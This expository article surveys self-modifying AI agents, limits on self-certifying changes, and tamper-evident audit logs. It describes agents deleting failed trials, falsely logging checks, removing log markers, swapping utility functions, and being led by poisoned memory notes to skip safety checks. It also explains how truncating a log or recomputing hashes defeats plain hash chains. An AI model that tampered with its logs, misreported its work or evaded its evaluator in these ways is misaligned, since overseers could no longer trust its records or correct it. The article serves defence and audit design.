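The DGM's logs link each change to the failure that prompted it. A reviewer could easily take the link as evidence that the agent studied the failure and fixed its cause. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) tested that inference using the public logs of six DGM runs.

When the DGM bases a change on a failed task, it picks the task at random from the parent's failures. A separate model reads the record of that failure and proposes a general improvement. The coding agent then implements the proposal without seeing the failure. If the record influences the change, the new agent should solve the chosen task more often than the parent's other failed tasks.

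Suppose a parent failed 30 tasks and its offspring solves 3 of them. If the choice of task made no difference, the chosen task would have a 3 in 30 chance of being among those 3. Adding these probabilities over 145 changes, He expected 16.4 of the chosen tasks to be solved, but 12 were. The new agents solved 8.3% of the chosen tasks and 11.6% of the parents' other failures, a difference of −3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8.2 to +2.0). The analysis had roughly a 90% chance of detecting an advantage of 8 points, so it could have missed a small effect but probably not a large one.

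The proposals suggest one reason. Early in one run, three different failures led to the same idea of letting the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. That feature is sensible whichever failure prompted it. He points out that this test would not detect a change that helps with every failure equally, so the records may still have been useful, even though they don't show that a change repaired the particular failure listed beside it.

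On SWE-bench, a typical edit in the DGM's main run fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. A simulation tested whether the DGM could have improved this much through selection alone. The simulated edits had no effect on average, but some happened to help, and the archive's rules selected among them. The best agent in the median simulation scored 51%, compared with 50% in the real run. The simulation took the spread of the edits' effects from the real run's logs, so the match shows only that selection alone could have produced the gain.

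Letting agents edit themselves did produce working agents more often. On SWE-bench, 49% of self-editing attempts succeeded in this, compared with 33% when the initial agent edited all its descendants. So the DGM's self-editing may have mattered mostly because it put more working agents in the archive to choose from.

If luck and selection play such a large part, a single run is weak evidence about the method. The best scores in the middle 90% of He's simulated runs ranged from 37% to 65%. Repeating the whole process would show how much of a gain is luck, but researchers seldom do this. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviewed 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 60% tested the result on tasks not used to select changes, but only 22% evaluated two or more repeats of the full process.

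### When an agent does respond to a failure

Failure records can steer changes when the editor sees them directly. In a study by He, Qwen3-4B, a small language model, revised its own written instructions after seeing one failed question and the correct answer. Of 27 working revisions, 14 fixed the question shown, against 7.6 expected by chance. In a second study, revisions fixed a failed question 20 percentage points more often when the model had seen that question than when it had seen a different failure from the same category. For Phi-4-mini, another small model, the difference was about 7 points and not statistically significant.

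Fixing the question did not make the agent better overall. In the first experiment, the revisions lowered accuracy across 180 questions by 19 points on average. Many rewrote the line that limited reasoning length and set the answer format. More than half of the answers newly marked wrong failed on form, for example because the model ran out of space or used a format the scorer did not accept. He later moved this line out of the editable text, and the average loss shrank to a point or less, although other parts of the experiment had changed too. The agents had lowered their own scores by altering something those scores depended on, which suggests that such edits are not always attempts to cheat.

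An agent's explanation for its change can be wrong even when the failure record is accurate. In one experiment, the instructions included a deliberately bad rule telling the model to write counts in words. The model answered "five", and the scorer marked this wrong because the expected answer was "5". In 6 of 12 such cases, the model wrongly concluded that it had not followed the rule. None of the 12 revisions solved the problem, and two stated the rule more firmly. The sample is small and one person classified it, but it shows why a plausible reason in the log is poor evidence that a change addresses the cause of the failure.

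He recommends recording three things for each change: whether it fixed the failure that prompted it, how many of the parent's other failures it fixed, and how many previously correct answers it broke. The comparison also requires the system to choose the failure at random. A loop that already stores the result of every task could do this with little extra work.

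## Can any system, in principle, certify its own changes?

A system can certify its own changes only in a limited sense. It can reject every change that it cannot prove beneficial, or it can test every change against a fixed benchmark within a fixed time. But if programs can run for any length of time, no automatic procedure can accept every real improvement and nothing else, even if the agent can neither see nor edit the procedure. The arguments come from logic, philosophy and statistics, and some apply only to agents that use proofs rather than tests.

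### Proof before every rewrite

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after this design but uses benchmark scores instead of proofs.

The original machine starts with two parts. One deals with the outside world, and the other searches for proofs. The searcher works from axioms, which are statements it takes as true. They describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, its environment and a utility function, which scores how well the machine does over the rest of its life. The searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that

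utility of switching to the new program now > utility of continuing to search.

When it finds such a pair, the machine runs the new program, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher. The right-hand side already includes any better rewrite that further searching would find. Schmidhuber therefore showed that, if the machine's axioms are consistent, it never makes a rewrite when waiting would have been better.

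The machine may even replace its utility function, but only if the replacement is better by the standard of the old one. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, illustrate why this matters with a chess-playing agent that finds a bug through which it can swap its utility function for one that always returns the top score. The agent has every reason to make the swap if it judges the future by the utility function it will have then, but not if it judges by its present function and foresees that it would stop trying to win at chess. For the refund agent, this means judging a change by the tests in force before it, not by tests introduced with it.

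The proofs are only as reliable as the axioms. Inconsistent axioms would let the machine prove any rewrite beneficial. Consistent axioms can still be false. If one stated that customers never claim twice for the same item, the machine could produce a valid proof in favour of a rule that pays them twice. The machine can also include the contents of its own storage in a proof, but this establishes only that certain locations held certain bits at a certain time. If someone had deleted 9 failures from a file, the proof would still describe the altered file accurately. Only the axioms about the environment connect that file to any real refunds.

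The machine must also skip every improvement it cannot prove, either because the axioms are too weak or because time runs out. Schmidhuber replies that humans can't do much either when no proof exists. But people often accept changes on evidence well short of proof, and so did some of his earlier learning programs, which measured whether rewards came faster after a change and undid the changes that had not helped.

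### Löb's theorem and the trusted successor

A rewritten machine that still has a proof searcher will make further changes. To approve the first rewrite, the original machine needs a reason to trust proofs that nobody has found yet. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, shows why this is difficult.

Let T be a consistent formal system that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. It would be convenient if T could prove, for every statement φ, that

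if T proves φ, then φ is true.

Löb showed that T can prove this only for statements φ that it can prove anyway, so T can't vouch in advance for its other proofs. To see why, suppose that T does prove the conditional for some φ. A technique due to Gödel produces a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves L, then φ is true". T can then reason as follows:

1. A proof of L would lead to a proof of φ, because T could confirm that it had proved L and then apply L.
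2. By assumption, T accepts that φ is true if T proves it. So if T proves L, then φ is true.
3. The conclusion of step 2 is L itself, so T has now proved L.
4. T confirms that it has proved L, and step 2 gives φ.

This result holds whatever φ means, so if T could prove, for every φ, that a proof of φ in T implies φ, it could also prove that 0 = 1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency, is the case where φ is "0 = 1".

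Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, applied this to agents that build similar successors. Suppose a parent acts only after proving in T that the action is safe, and it wants a successor that follows the same rule. The parent can prove that the successor will take only actions that T proves safe, but Löb's theorem blocks the step from there to the conclusion that those actions will be safe. The parent can't check the proofs one at a time, because a more capable successor will find proofs that the parent has not thought of. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents a later paper on "Vingean reflection", the name for this kind of reasoning about one's future versions.

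A parent agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker formal system than its own. But then each generation can prove less than the last, and eventually the system can't be weakened any further. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around this, but they have odd side effects. One workaround leaves the agent believing that standard set theory is inconsistent.

Löb's theorem doesn't directly limit agents that test their changes, since they never claim that everything they accept is true. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch conditions under which such agents would keep their properties over time. An agent can believe without contradiction that its tests are right 95% of the time, but it still needs a basis for that figure.

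### Systems that assert their own consistency

Some weak systems are exceptions to Gödel's theorem. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, calls a system self-justifying if one of its theorems states that it is consistent and it is in fact consistent. The first condition is easy to meet by adding an axiom stating that 0 = 1 cannot be derived from the system's axioms, including the new one. In most systems, however, adding that axiom makes the system inconsistent.

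Willard's systems avoid the contradiction by giving up parts of standard arithmetic. Most of them do not assume that every two numbers have a product. They can still state that 6 × 7 = 42, and many can prove every theorem of standard arithmetic that says all numbers have some mechanically checkable property. Nearly all of them also lack modus ponens, the rule that derives "B" from "A" and "if A, then B". The systems that keep a standard method of proof must give up more arithmetic, including the assumption that every number has a next one.

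Willard compares the added axiom to an instinctive faith, which is less than a full proof. The system assumes the axiom from the start, and Willard proves from outside the system that the assumption is justified. The refund agent could similarly store a line stating that its tests are reliable, but a reviewer would learn nothing from that line unless somebody had checked the tests.

### A fuel gauge checked against itself

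In the early 2000s, the philosophers Jonathan Vogel and Stewart Cohen raised a related problem, usually called bootstrapping. In Vogel's example, a driver trusts her fuel gauge without having checked it. The gauge reads full, so she believes the tank is full. She also sees that the gauge reads full, and concludes that it was right this time. After a hundred readings, she has a record of a hundred correct results and infers that the gauge is reliable, but her record would be just as good if the needle were stuck.

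Vogel was arguing against reliabilism, the view that a belief can count as knowledge if a reliable process produced it. If the gauge happens to work, each of the driver's steps seems to give her knowledge, yet she clearly hasn't tested the gauge. Cohen argued that the problem affects any theory that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know it is reliable. One reply is that the driver must first establish that the gauge is reliable, but then she needs another instrument, and the same question arises about that one. Philosophers still disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong. In practice, the driver needs a reading that could differ from the gauge's, such as one from a dipstick.

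This argument does not depend on formal proofs, so it applies directly to agents that test their changes. If the refund agent writes the same misreading of the returns policy into both a rule and its test, the test cannot reveal the mistake, just as checking a fuel gauge against its own reading cannot reveal that it is stuck. Most tests are better than that, because code can crash or produce an answer that the agent did not expect. Even a driver with a stuck gauge would notice the fault after 300 miles, because they know that driving uses fuel. The value of a test as evidence depends on how likely it was to come out differently if the change was bad.

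### A candidate that is good only if rejected

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, consider any gate that is a computer program and always finishes with a verdict. It could be a set of tests, a reward model or an automated reviewer. They represent the current agent as a program p and the proposed replacement as a program q, and they measure quality with a very simple score:

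J(p) = 1 if p, given the input 0, eventually stops and outputs 1; otherwise J(p) = 0.

A gate is sound if it accepts q only when J(q) > J(p), and complete if it accepts q whenever J(q) > J(p). Theorem 1 states that no such gate can be both. The proof constructs a candidate that the gate must misjudge:

1. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so J(p) = 0.
2. Let q be a program that runs the gate on the pair (p, q). If the gate accepts, q outputs 0, and if the gate rejects, q outputs 1. A classical result, Kleene's recursion theorem, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.
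3. If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so the gate is not sound.
4. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is not complete.

A crude version for the refund agent would be a rule that checks for its own approval record. It handles every claim correctly until it finds one, then pays every claim. The evaluator could catch this rule by running it with a dummy approval in place, but it could not catch every rule of this kind, because q can contain a copy of whatever procedure the evaluator uses.

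Moser and colleagues say that the techniques are classical, and that Theorem 1 is close to Rice's theorem, the 1953 result that no program can decide non-trivial questions about what other programs do. Their Theorem 2 shows that even without having to judge every candidate, no search can be guaranteed to find some improvement whenever the list of proposals contains one. This holds even if the search program can read the code that generates the proposals. The proof uses a list with one candidate that works only if the search does not choose it, followed by endless copies of the old agent.

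A gate can have either guarantee alone, since rejecting everything makes it sound and accepting everything makes it complete. The Gödel machine is a more useful gate that is sound as long as its axioms are true, but Moser and colleagues show that any gate of this type misses infinitely many real improvements. To prove that q improves on p, the gate has to prove that p fails, and p may fail by running forever even though the axioms can't prove that it does. Some researchers think that requiring proofs is worthwhile despite the missed improvements. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that progress in software verification and language models is a reason to revisit systems whose self-modifications must carry proofs.

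### Why moving the gate outside does not help

Nothing in the proof of Theorem 1 depends on who wrote the gate or where it runs. An external evaluator on a locked server is still a program that returns a verdict, so some candidate defeats it. Moser and colleagues work through several other ways of protecting a gate:

- **A random gate** might be wrong up to a third of the time on any candidate. An ordinary program could simulate all of its coin flips and take the more likely verdict, which would produce the gate that Theorem 1 rules out.
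- **A gate with memory** may judge the same candidate differently later. In each state it can reach, there is still some candidate that it misjudges.
- **A hidden gate** stops the proposer from building the bad candidate by the recipe above, but that candidate still exists. The proposer can also learn to predict the gate from its past verdicts.

Hiding the gate therefore defends against a particular attacker. It can work well, especially if the proposer learns as little as it does under SEAL, which returns only "accept" or "reject". The self-referential construction fails completely if the proposer gets no feedback and cannot model the gate. Few improvement loops could work like that, because the proposer usually needs to know what went wrong last time.

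The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a program of the kind it covers. That leaves open whether people do any better. A reviewer who only checks whether the tests passed adds nothing to the automatic gate.

Theorem 1 is a worst-case result and doesn't estimate how often a real agent would produce a candidate that defeats its gate. It does show that preventing the agent from modifying the gate doesn't make the gate safe for every possible change.

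### Bounded tests and falling quality

Real evaluators put a time limit on each test, and this restores a weaker guarantee. Moser and colleagues replace J with a bounded score J_T, which is 1 only if the program outputs 1 within T steps. They also limit the number of proposals and the time for generating each one. The evaluator can then run everything and return the first candidate that beats the current agent on J_T. Any candidate it returns raises J_T, and it will find one if the proposals within the limits include one.

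The self-referential candidate no longer works because it would have to run the evaluator inside itself. The evaluator runs each candidate for up to T steps, so it takes more than T steps in total, and the candidate runs out of time and scores 0.

The guarantee covers only the bounded score, which can rise with each accepted change while real quality falls. For example, the refund agent might face ten kinds of claim, with an evaluator that allows one minute for each. The original agent gets all ten right, but it waits for the warehouse to confirm each return, so it times out on every test. Each new version decides one more kind of claim instantly and correctly, but wrongly refuses another kind. The table follows the paper's construction, with the refund story added.

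| Version | Right within a minute (measured score) | Right but too slow | Wrong | All correct (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that accepts any rise in the measured score approves all five changes. It applies its rule correctly each time, and the agent doesn't need to know anything about the gate or intend to deceive it. Keeping the evaluator separate and hidden would not change any number in the table.

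The example is contrived, since few developers would start from an agent that is always right and always scores zero. Moser and colleagues suggest periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss in this case. A longer limit helps with slow answers but would not reveal errors on claims that the tests leave out.

The recovery also becomes harder once the agent interacts with an outside world. To get an exact guarantee in that setting, Moser and colleagues assume a finite set of actions and observations, a fixed number of steps and known probabilities for how the environment responds. A board game can meet these conditions, but a shop owner does not know the exact probabilities of what customers will do.

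### How much can the agent's evidence reveal?

Even with unlimited computing time, a gate can't separate good changes from bad ones if the evidence looks the same for both. Guo and colleagues quantify this limit with the total variation distance (TV) between two probability distributions. P₊ is the distribution of everything the agent can observe when a change does no harm, and P₋ is the distribution when the change makes things worse. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₊ and P₋ give to the same observable event. It is 0 if the evidence looks the same in both cases and 1 if the evidence separates them perfectly.

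Let α be the probability that the gate rejects a harmless change, and β the probability that it accepts a harmful one. For any gate that uses only this evidence,

α + β ≥ 1 − TV.

Suppose the gate accepts exactly when the evidence falls in some set A. Then α = 1 − P₊(A) and β = P₋(A), so α + β = 1 − (P₊(A) − P₋(A)). The difference in parentheses is at most TV, so α + β ≥ 1 − TV.

If TV = 0.2, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.8, so at least one of them is 0.4 or more. For example, harmless changes might pass the agent's tests 60% of the time and harmful ones 40% of the time. A gate that accepts every change that passes then has α = 0.4 and β = 0.4. With easier tests, the pass rates might be 99% and 79%, which also gives TV = 0.2. The same gate would then reject only 1% of harmless changes but accept 79% of harmful ones. The stuck fuel gauge is the case TV = 0, where the error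 rates add up to at least 1 and the driver can do no better than guess.

A developer can choose which error to limit, at the expense of the other. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) proposes a gate that certifies each change against a fixed error budget. Its statistical guarantees hold however often someone checks the results. If a gate's budget allowed it to accept 5% of harmful changes and TV were 0.2, it would have to reject at least 75% of the harmless ones.

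Guo and colleagues state the limit for gates that rely on the agent's own evidence, but it applies equally to an independent approver who sees only that evidence. They also point out that if the agent's evidence is very informative, TV is high and the limit allows both errors to be small.

Outside evidence helps only if it differs between good and bad changes. For example, if warehouse records showed a mismatch after 90% of harmful changes to the refund rules and 10% of harmless ones, adding those records would raise TV to at least 0.8 and lower the minimum sum of the errors to 0.2 or less. The bank's count of payments would add nothing if good and bad rules led to the same number of payments, even if the count were accurate and the agent could not alter it. To estimate TV, the shop would need past changes already known to be good or bad, and the agent's own tests could not supply those labels.

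## How can records be kept so that the agent cannot rewrite them?

Code outside the agent's control should write the log, and the agent should be able to read it but not change it. A hash chain or similar structure lets a reviewer check whether anyone else has altered the log. Some entries may still be missing, and others may have been false from the start. Altered, missing and false entries need different remedies, and the refund agent's log could have any of these problems.

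| Property | How the refund log could lack it | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Protected: the agent cannot alter or delete old entries | The agent deletes its 9 failed trials | Append-only permissions |
| Tamper-evident: a reviewer can detect an alteration | An administrator turns a failure into a success without leaving a trace | A hash chain whose latest hash is also stored elsewhere |
| Complete: nothing is missing | A trial crashes before the program saves its result | A second record with a different writer |
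| Accurate: entries were true when written | The agent notes that it checked a receipt when it didn't | Entries written by the code that does the checking |

Companies often claim several of these at once. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) lists "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" among six common claims about agents. No set of records could prove that a log is tamper-proof. A reviewer can at best establish that nobody has altered the log since a certain time, and needs evidence from outside the log to show that it is complete.

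### Permission to add but not to change

A database can make records append-only by letting an account insert rows but not update or delete them. The restriction has to apply to the account that runs the agent's commands, and that account must not be able to lift it.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a system that divides planning, approval, execution and auditing among four roles. The system keeps its log outside the part of the disk where the agent may write. The operating system enforces this boundary with a sandbox, which limits the files a program can access.

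When Jing tested the sandbox with real commands, it blocked writes outside the agent's workspace on every disk volume, but it blocked deletions only on the volume that held the workspace. Of the 66 commands that gave a usable test, one deleted a decoy file on another volume without an error message. A log on that volume would have been safe from editing but not from deletion, so developers need to test write and deletion protection separately.

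Append-only permissions also don't restrict the administrator who sets them. If a reviewer has to rule out changes by the administrator, or by an agent that has gained the administrator's access, changes must be detectable from the log itself.

### The hash chain

A cryptographic hash function H turns any input into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, a slightly different input gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A hash chain uses this to tie each log entry to all earlier ones. If rᵢ is the i-th entry, the logger stores it together with

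hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ),

where h₀ is a fixed starting value. A reviewer recomputes the hashes from the beginning and compares them with the stored ones.

Suppose the refund log has 40 entries and the agent changes entry 35 from a failure to a success. The reviewer's h₃₅ no longer matches the stored one. If the agent deletes entry 35 instead, the reviewer combines h₃₄ with r₃₆, and the result does not match the stored h₃₆. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an agent authorisation service that also includes a running number in each hash. The service's checker reports the first break and distinguishes a gap in the numbers from a wrong predecessor or an altered entry.

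An agent that can write to the whole file can get around the chain in two ways. It can delete entry 35 and recompute every later hash, because anyone can run H. It can also delete the last 9 entries, which is easier because it doesn't have to recompute any hashes. The hash h₃₁ depends only on the first 31 entries, so the shortened chain is identical to the one that existed after run 31 and passes every check.

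A keyed hash prevents the recomputation because only someone who holds the secret key can produce valid entries. But the logger has to keep that key somewhere, often on a machine that an attacker might take over. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) proposed a way to protect the entries written before such a takeover that takes little computation. The logger uses a one-way function to derive a new key for each entry, then discards the old key. An intruder who arrives at entry 31 finds the current key but can't use it to derive the earlier key needed to forge entry 20.

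Kelsey later pointed out that cryptographic audit logs work only if the machine is honest when it writes them (quoted in Travis H., 2006, *Interesting bit of a quote*). Keys also don't prevent someone from deleting entries from the end of a chain, since the remaining entries are genuine.

### Storing the latest hash elsewhere

To expose a shortened log, the logger can send the latest hash and the number of entries to a place the agent can't change, which is called anchoring. After the last trial, the shop's logger might send (40, h₄₀) to its accountant. A reviewer who later receives 31 entries knows 9 are missing, and a rewritten file of 40 entries would end in the wrong hash. If the log has grown to 60 entries, the reviewer recomputes h₄₀ from the first 40 and compares it with the anchored hash.

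An anchor protects only the entries that came before it. If the logger had last sent one after run 30, the file of 31 successes would still pass. For 40 trials, sending an anchor after every run takes almost no work. The logger must send the anchors, because the agent could delete the failures before sending (31, h₃₁). The accountant should also keep every anchor and question any fall in the count.

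The best place for the anchor depends on who might alter the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists trusted timestamping services, public transparency logs and ledgers shared between organisations as alternatives to a blockchain. It notes that a log under the operator's control can reveal changes but still requires trust in the operator. If the shop is worried only about its agent, a separate account that the agent can't reach is enough. If a customer or regulator has to check the shop itself, someone outside the shop needs to hold the anchor.

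A blockchain can keep records that the agent cannot rewrite, but it requires many machines to agree and adds a delay. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) describes this as impractical for a single small device. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) sends its anchors to a blockchain in the background so that the agent doesn't have to wait. It claims that any change to the events it has received can be detected, but not that it receives every event.

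### Checking a long log with a short proof

To confirm one entry in a hash chain, a reviewer may have to check a large part of the log. Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimate in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that this could take 800 MB of data for a log of 80 million events. Their system needed 3 KB because it arranges the hashes in a tree.

The tree is a version of the Merkle tree. For a log of eight entries, the logger first hashes each entry to get a₁ to a₈. It then hashes these in pairs, from b₁₂ = H(a₁, a₂) to b₇₈ = H(a₇, a₈). Two more hashes cover the halves of the log, c₁₋₄ = H(b₁₂, b₃₄) and c₅₋₈ = H(b₅₆, b₇₈). The root, H(c₁₋₄, c₅₋₈), covers all eight entries. The logger publishes this root instead of the latest hash in a chain.

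An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. For entry 3, the logger supplies the entry and the hashes a₄, b₁₂ and c₅₋₈. The reviewer computes a₃ from the entry, then b₃₄, c₁₋₄ and the root, and compares this root with the published one. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for one entry in a log of 80 million needs about 27 hashes.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown since an earlier check. Suppose the reviewer saved the root, c₁₋₄, when the log had four entries. The logger then publishes a root for eight entries and supplies c₅₋₈. The reviewer combines c₁₋₄ with c₅₋₈, and if the result equals the new root, the first four entries have not changed. The proof needs a few more hashes when the sizes are not powers of two, but it stays short.

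These proofs help only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach treat the logger as completely untrusted, so it might show different versions of the log to different auditors, with valid proofs for each. To catch this, the auditors must compare the roots they receive, or the logger must publish a single root that everyone can see. Crosby and Wallach also assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible and that some auditor checks every published root. If the logger can predict that a root will go unchecked, it can tamper with the entries that root covers.

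Much of this grew out of work on dating documents. In 1991, Haber and Stornetta's *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* proposed linking timestamps with hashes so that a timestamping service could not backdate one without detection. Certificate Transparency later used Merkle trees in public logs of the certificates that browsers use to identify websites, so that a site's owner can look for any issued in its name without permission. *SoK* (2023), a survey of such systems, gives three broad aims: the log should be verifiably append-only, people should be able to look things up in it, and everyone should see the same contents.

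*Right to History* (2026) uses the Merkle tree from Certificate Transparency to log an agent's actions. For 40 refund trials, a plain chain with an anchor works just as well. A tree is worth using when the log is very long, or when a reviewer should see one customer's refund but not the others.

### The code that acts should write the entry

If the refund agent writes that it checked a receipt when it didn't, a hash chain will protect the false statement. The program that looks up the receipt can record the check much more reliably.

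Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, built a defence on this idea. It counters an attack in which someone adds false notes to an agent's memory, for example that a source "has been processed previously". The agent reads the note as its own and skips a required safety check. Their system, PoEM, has a separate log that only the action-execution code can write to. This code adds an entry to a keyed hash chain when the check actually runs. If the agent proposes to skip a check, the following happens:

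1. Ordinary code verifies the whole chain.
2. It looks for an entry recording the same check on the same item.
3. If the chain is intact and the entry exists, the agent may skip the check.
4. Otherwise the system runs the check, whatever the agent's memory contains.

Rahman and Kim tested this on three simulated tasks: adding a medical record, answering a question and completing a purchase. Without a defence, reworded false notes made OpenAI's GPT-4o skip the check in 295 of 300 trials and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B skip it in 133. With PoEM, neither model skipped the check in any of 300 trials. Repeating every check would also have stopped every attack, but PoEM did so without blocking any skip that a real earlier check justified.

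They also tried accepting only notes with a valid cryptographic signature. This barely helped, because a signature only identifies who wrote a note. The attacker in their scenario controls a plugin that is allowed to write to memory, so the false notes carry valid signatures.

The zero follows almost directly from the design, since ordinary code makes the decision and the attacker is assumed to have no access to the log. The failure of a simpler version of PoEM is more informative. That version accepted any entry showing that the check had run, so it failed when the attacker added a fake entry or relied on a real check of a different item. The refund log therefore needs to state which order each receipt check was for. PoEM also lets an old check count indefinitely, so Rahman and Kim recommend that checks expire when the facts can change.

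PoEM assumes that the attacker can't modify the agent's code, but a self-modifying agent often can. Agent 114 did so when it removed its log markers. For such an agent, the code that executes and logs actions has to sit outside the editable part of the harness, along with the evaluator and the key. The agent also must not be able to trigger a "receipt checked" entry without a real check.

### Grading what the agent claims

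An execution log can show that a check ran, but agents also draw conclusions that no single action settles. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Interpretation*, let the model propose such conclusions as records while the harness decides whether to store them and how much weight they deserve. Each claim has one of four grades, shown here for the claim that a customer returned an item:

- **Open:** nobody has supplied a record.
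- **Filled:** the agent has written that the item came back, without a source.
- **Cited:** the agent refers to receipt 118, and the harness has confirmed that this receipt exists.
- **Witnessed:** the harness has queried the warehouse itself and stored the answer.

The original version concerns software, where a citation points to a line of code and a witness is a program run that reproduces a fault. Only the harness can fill the witness slot, so if the model writes that it reproduced a fault, the claim can be graded "cited" at most. The harness also rejects a final answer that contradicts a stored result or leaves a required record open. A third party can recompute the grades and the decision from the stored records without running the model again.

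He and colleagues tested the strongest grade on 142 pairs of small programs, one faulty and one repaired. The harness confirmed the fault in all 142 faulty programs and in none of the repaired ones, although the agent tried to demonstrate a fault in 138 of the repaired programs. Two crash reports that the researchers forged by hand would have passed the harness's check, but no agent produced such a forgery in the tests.

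The "cited" grade is much weaker, because the receipt can exist but be for another item. The stored records also omit proposals that the harness refused. That is reasonable for answering one question, but a reviewer judging a self-modifying agent would want to know if a claim was accepted on its twentieth attempt, so the audit log should include refusals.

Having the harness keep the records did not seem to make the agents worse at their work. The open-weight model GLM-5's ranking score for finding the lines responsible for a bug rose from 0.323 to 0.633 on one set of Java bugs. Most of the gain seems to have come from lasting records and a list of unresolved items. The comparison is rough because He and colleagues ran the ordinary agent only once.

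A log that no one has altered may still contain text that an attacker planted for the agent to read later.

### Finding entries that were never written

Zhao illustrates missing entries with an invented firm whose agent sends documents by email. Company policy requires a person to approve every attachment that leaves the firm. The agent's log lists three emails, but the mail gateway, which another team runs, delivered four. The log's signatures and hash chain verify despite the missing entry.

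Adding more cryptography to an agent's log can't reveal an email the agent never logged. Zhao's proof compares two possible histories. In one, the agent sent three approved emails and logged them. In the other, it also sent a fourth, unapproved email and didn't log it. The log is the same in both histories, and so are any signatures, hash chains or outside anchors of it. A check based only on this log must therefore produce the same result in both, so it can't certify that every email was approved without being wrong in the second.

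The reviewer therefore needs a second record that the agent doesn't write, and should check each record against the other. An email that appears only in the gateway's record is missing from the agent's log, and one that appears only in the agent's log may be invented. For refunds, the second record could be the bank statement. Trial runs move no money, so the shop would need another record for them, such as a list of started runs kept by the computer that launches them.

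In a preprint that Zhao cites, Dai and colleagues planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that a harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. Because the errors were planted, the test didn't measure how often real logs go wrong.

A second record may not settle the question either. The invented firm's fourth email could have come from an employee using the same account, so Zhao leaves the question undecided until the gateway also records which program sent each message. In another of Zhao's cases, a storage migration destroyed an hour of approval records. An email sent in that hour may have been approved, so it would be a mistake to report a violation. A reviewer can refute "a person approved every email" with one clear exception, but can confirm it only with a record that would have shown any exception.

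Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to support automatic logging, but as Zhao points out, it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. The duties start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

### Entries lost by accident

A log can also lose entries when several programs write to it at once. Jing's system recorded every step when it handled one case at a time, but it lost 9.66% of the records with two programs writing simultaneously, 21.93% with four, and 31.32% with eight. Twelve lines were also damaged. If the shop ran its trials eight at a time and lost records at the 31.32% rate, 12 or 13 of the 40 would be missing even though no one had deleted them.

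Jing fixed this by making each program lock the file, write its entry in one operation and wait until the disk had stored it. No records were lost in five runs each with one, two, four and eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. These results come from one implementation on one Windows computer, so the percentages won't carry over to other systems. The fault is still easy to introduce and hard to notice. The program that read Jing's log silently skipped damaged lines, so counting them required a separate check.

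A hash chain can split when programs write to it in parallel. If two programs both read h₃₁ and each add an entry based on it, the log fails its check even though nobody has tampered with it. A single logging service that accepts entries one at a time prevents this. The harness can also write a start entry before each run, so that a start entry without a result points to a crash.

Long logs can become slow to search. At 50,000 lines, Jing's system took about 164 milliseconds to find a recent approval, because it read the file from the beginning. Reading backwards from the end cut this to under a millisecond. Finding the oldest record still took 228 milliseconds, down from 676. Jing estimates that a few hundred decisions a day would produce a 50,000-line log within a month or two.

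### Storage, deletion and corrections

The log entries need little space. PoEM stores little more than the action, the item and the hashes, using about 200 bytes per event, so 100,000 events take roughly 21 MB. Full transcripts of an agent's work are far larger, but the shop can keep them in ordinary storage and put only their hashes in the log. Rahman and Kim measured 1.5 milliseconds to verify 1,000 entries and 150 milliseconds to verify 100,000. Checking only the new entries each time would avoid most of this work.

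The refund log may contain personal data, such as names, addresses and complaints, that the shop may later have to delete by law, but removing an entry would break the chain. The design in *aiAuthZ* keeps the personal details in encrypted form beside each entry. The entry's hash covers the decision and a hash of the details, but not the encrypted text. The service can therefore erase the encrypted text when the retention period ends without breaking the chain. The service also marks the entry as redacted and adds a new entry recording the redaction.

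*aiAuthZ* concludes that a person's data can be erased without breaking the audit history. The hash of the erased details remains, so whether this satisfies a particular privacy law is a question for lawyers. If the details were only a phone number, someone could recover it by hashing every possible number, unless the logger had added a random value before hashing and erased that too. With Crosby and Wallach's tree, the logger can instead delete old events under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else.

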